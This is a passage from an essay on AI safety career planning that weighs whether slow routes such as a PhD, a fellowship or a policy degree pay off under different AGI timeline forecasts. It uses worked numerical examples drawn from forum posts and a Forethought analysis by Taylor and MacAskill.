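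The full comparison would take about ten years. But in a quicker version, reviewers could rate both groups' research proposals after two years, which would at least show whether the students were learning to choose better questions.

### Personal fit against forecast dates

Lawsen argues in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* that people gain more from asking how well a particular PhD suits them than from studying timeline forecasts. He guessed that the typical view at 80,000 Hours was similar, though he wasn't speaking for the organisation. If a six-year delay leaves a career with 45% of its value, as he calculated, the delay is worthwhile for anyone whose impact it would slightly more than double.

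A critic in the comments agreed with Lawsen about personal fit but not about the conclusion. The critic argued that because forecast dates had been getting closer, fewer people should probably do PhDs than before, and each would need a better fit to justify one. The critic also worried that the post would nudge more people into PhDs. Lawsen replied that deciding what share of a community should do each job is usually a poor way to allocate talent. He summarised his argument as saying that fit can change the value of the options enormously while forecasts don't change it very much, and the critic mainly disputed the claim about forecasts.

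That first claim depends on which forecasts are changing. Moving the median from 25 years to 20 raises the requirement for five extra years only from 1.15 to 1.19, so almost nobody should change their plans. Moving it from six years to 18 months raises the requirement from 1.8 to 10. Lawsen was writing when the Metaculus median was four and a half years away, close to the point where changes in forecasts start to matter a great deal.

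Both sides can be right when the median forecast is further out. Suppose, using invented figures, that a PhD would make 40 out of 100 students 1.1 times as productive in research, 30 of them 1.5 times, 20 twice and 10 three times. With a 23-year median, 60 should do the PhD, and with a six-year median, 30 should. The critic is therefore right that fewer people should go. But 70 of the 100 should make the same choice under either forecast, so most students would learn more from finding out how much a PhD would help them than from the forecast.

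With an 18-month median, none of the 100 should start a PhD. Lawsen adds that if AI arrives soon, it will probably come from scaling up current methods, and academics have trouble working on the most advanced models. A PhD would then be least useful when the delay does the most harm. He also thinks it looks like a mistake for people to start a PhD before checking whether they can get the job they want without one.

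A commenter on *AI safety researcher career review*, another forum version of 80,000 Hours' advice, made the same criticism and asked for more on other options and the downsides of starting a PhD "given plausible AI timelines".

### The argmax exercise

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* offers newcomers a way to make this choice. "Argmax" means the option that gives the highest value. The reader estimates the probability that AGI arrives in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and writes down what they would do if they were certain of each date. They then estimate how much each plan would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe, multiply that by the probability of its date, and work towards the plan with the highest score. The author admits that the post is based on only a few hours of thought.

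Tom, a hypothetical software engineer, gives the three dates probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. The table shows his guesses about the impact of his three plans, in arbitrary units.

| Tom's plan | AGI in 2027 | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2042 | Average, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For 2027: apply for engineering jobs now | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3.0 |
| For 2032: a fellowship, then research jobs | 0.2 | 4 | 7 | 3.8 |
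| For 2042: a PhD | 0 | 1 | 9 | 3.1 |

The exercise counts each plan only if the AI arrives on the date the plan was made for. The scores are 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for applying now, 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for the fellowship and 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 for the PhD, so by this method Tom should do the PhD. The last column also counts what each plan achieves if the AI arrives on one of the other dates, which gives the fellowship the highest score. The exercise partly allows for this by suggesting that risk-averse people blend their plans, hence the "~" in its title, but the full table is a better guide for everyone.

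The answer also depends on guesses that Tom can't check. The PhD would be the best option if its impact in 2042 were at least 11.2 instead of 9. A commenter argued that aspiring researchers badly underestimate what they could do if AGI came soon, especially in policy or public outreach. If Tom's impact in 2027 from starting work now were 4 instead of 1, that plan's average would rise to 3.9 and it would be the best option.

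Other commenters objected to the dates. One who expected AGI within five years thought 2024, 2026 and 2028 would have been better, and the author agreed that readers could pick their own. The post mentions 2023 as a possible arrival year, so 2027 was probably about four years away when the post appeared. A newcomer today would need later dates.

A deeper objection is that the exercise treats the plan as a single choice. Someone certain of when AGI will arrive has no reason to pick a plan that would teach them more about the date, or about whether they are any good at research. But Tom could do a fellowship, find out within months whether research suits him, and apply for a PhD later if AGI still seems far off. One commenter suggested comparing policies of this kind, such as following one strategy until 2027 and changing it if AGI hasn't arrived by then. This is harder to calculate than the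 exercise's three multiplications, but it is closer to how people make career decisions.

The author also lets people set a minimum impact they want to have if AGI arrives in 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord would probably object. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, lists among the common mistakes choosing a plan to minimise regret instead of to maximise impact.

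### Is a year of work now worth more than a year later?

So far, the required ratio gives equal weight to a year of research in 2028 and one in 2033. The estimate that a year's work is worth 10–20% more if done one year earlier comes from a commenter under Lawsen's post, who estimated that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and would still be growing by 10–20% or more when the dangerous period came. The figure is for community-building work, though the commenter expected research to gain from an early start too.

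If the work loses a further share g of its value for every year of delay, each extra year multiplies the required ratio by (1 + g). The table shows this effect for a route that takes five years longer, along with an adjustment, based on Forethought's analysis, that lowers the ratio.

| Assumption about when work counts | Median 1.5 years away | 6 years | 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 10 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
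| Work is worth 10% more for each year earlier | 16 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 15% more | 20 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 20% more | 25 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Work is worth 40% more if AI takes over five years to arrive | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Growth of the field matters most to people who expect a long wait. With a 23-year median, a 15% yearly premium doubles the requirement, a larger effect than cutting the median to six years.

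The commenter also said that a year of labour now could be worth three to ten times a year of labour in ten years. A premium of 10–20% a year compounds to between 2.6 and 6.2 over ten years, so a tenfold difference needs about 26% a year. Someone replying to the argmax post similarly argued that being one researcher among 300 seems more useful than being one among 1,500. A field growing 40% a year goes from 300 to 1,500 researchers in under five years. If each person's value fell in proportion, the requirement at a six-year median would rise about fivefold, to 9. This is probably an upper limit, because new researchers open up new problems as well as compete for old ones. If Lawsen is right that a field full of juniors needs more leads, the requirement would also be lower for anyone whose slow route leads to such a role.

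The Forethought analysis by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill addresses the related claim that people should focus on worlds where AI arrives soon because their work achieves more there. Taylor and MacAskill point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. Each estimated the chances that humanity would avoid four other failures if takeover were prevented, including a tiny group seizing power and society settling on bad values too early. They multiplied these four probabilities to get their estimates of the future's value.

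Taylor's result is 0.21 if AI research is fully automated by 2027 and 0.27 if that happens by 2035. MacAskill's are 0.044 and 0.068. The later future is therefore 29% more valuable by Taylor's figures and 54% more valuable by MacAskill's. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would have reason to prioritize the 2027 world only if they could cut the risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

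Taylor and MacAskill both put the value lower again for 2045, mainly because they think authoritarian governments would have more influence by then. Taylor gives 0.14 for that date, but her four probabilities multiply to 0.16, so the drop is a little smaller than stated. Her estimates are three to five times MacAskill's. Both say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the short scenario first.

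The adjustment makes little difference to a newcomer choosing a route. At a six-year median, it lowers the requirement only from 1.8 to 1.7, because someone who took the fast route would still be working in the later, more valuable worlds. Taylor and MacAskill also think experienced people who can do useful work immediately should probably still focus on short timelines. Their analysis is therefore a reason not to dismiss slow routes, but only a weak reason to choose one.

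*Timelines to what?* considers a two-year master's in public policy, starting in January 2027, that would make someone 40% more effective each year afterwards until the end of 2036. It uses estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. Most of their importance falls after the degree would end: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and the rest later. Up to the end of 2036, a person who skips the degree can affect 60% of the total, while a person who takes it can affect 45%. The degree has to make them 60/45 = 1.33 times as effective to be worth the delay, so a 40% gain is just enough.

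The post then triples the weight of everything before 2029, on the grounds that fewer people will be working on the problem and it is easier to see what needs doing. The requirement rises to 90/45 = 2, and the degree is no longer worth it. The author based the tripling on survey answers to a slightly different question and says it could be totally wrong, but the example shows that a modest-looking weight on the next two years can change a career decision.

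In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney lists reasons for acting on short and on long timelines, and finds those for short ones a bit stronger. Some of the reasons depend on how likely a person thinks an AI catastrophe is. If it seems unlikely overall, most of the danger probably lies in worlds where AI comes unusually soon. If it seems almost certain, a person might do better to work on worlds where AI comes later, because success is more likely there.

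Delaney suggests planning around the 30th percentile of a forecast instead of the median. With a constant yearly chance and a six-year median, the 30th percentile is 3.1 years away. Using that as the median raises the multiplier needed to justify a five-year delay from 1.8 to 3.1, slightly more than the tripling the commenter hoped a PhD might bring. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic, and thinks high-school students should plan for later dates than people already working at AI companies, even if both groups believe the same forecast.
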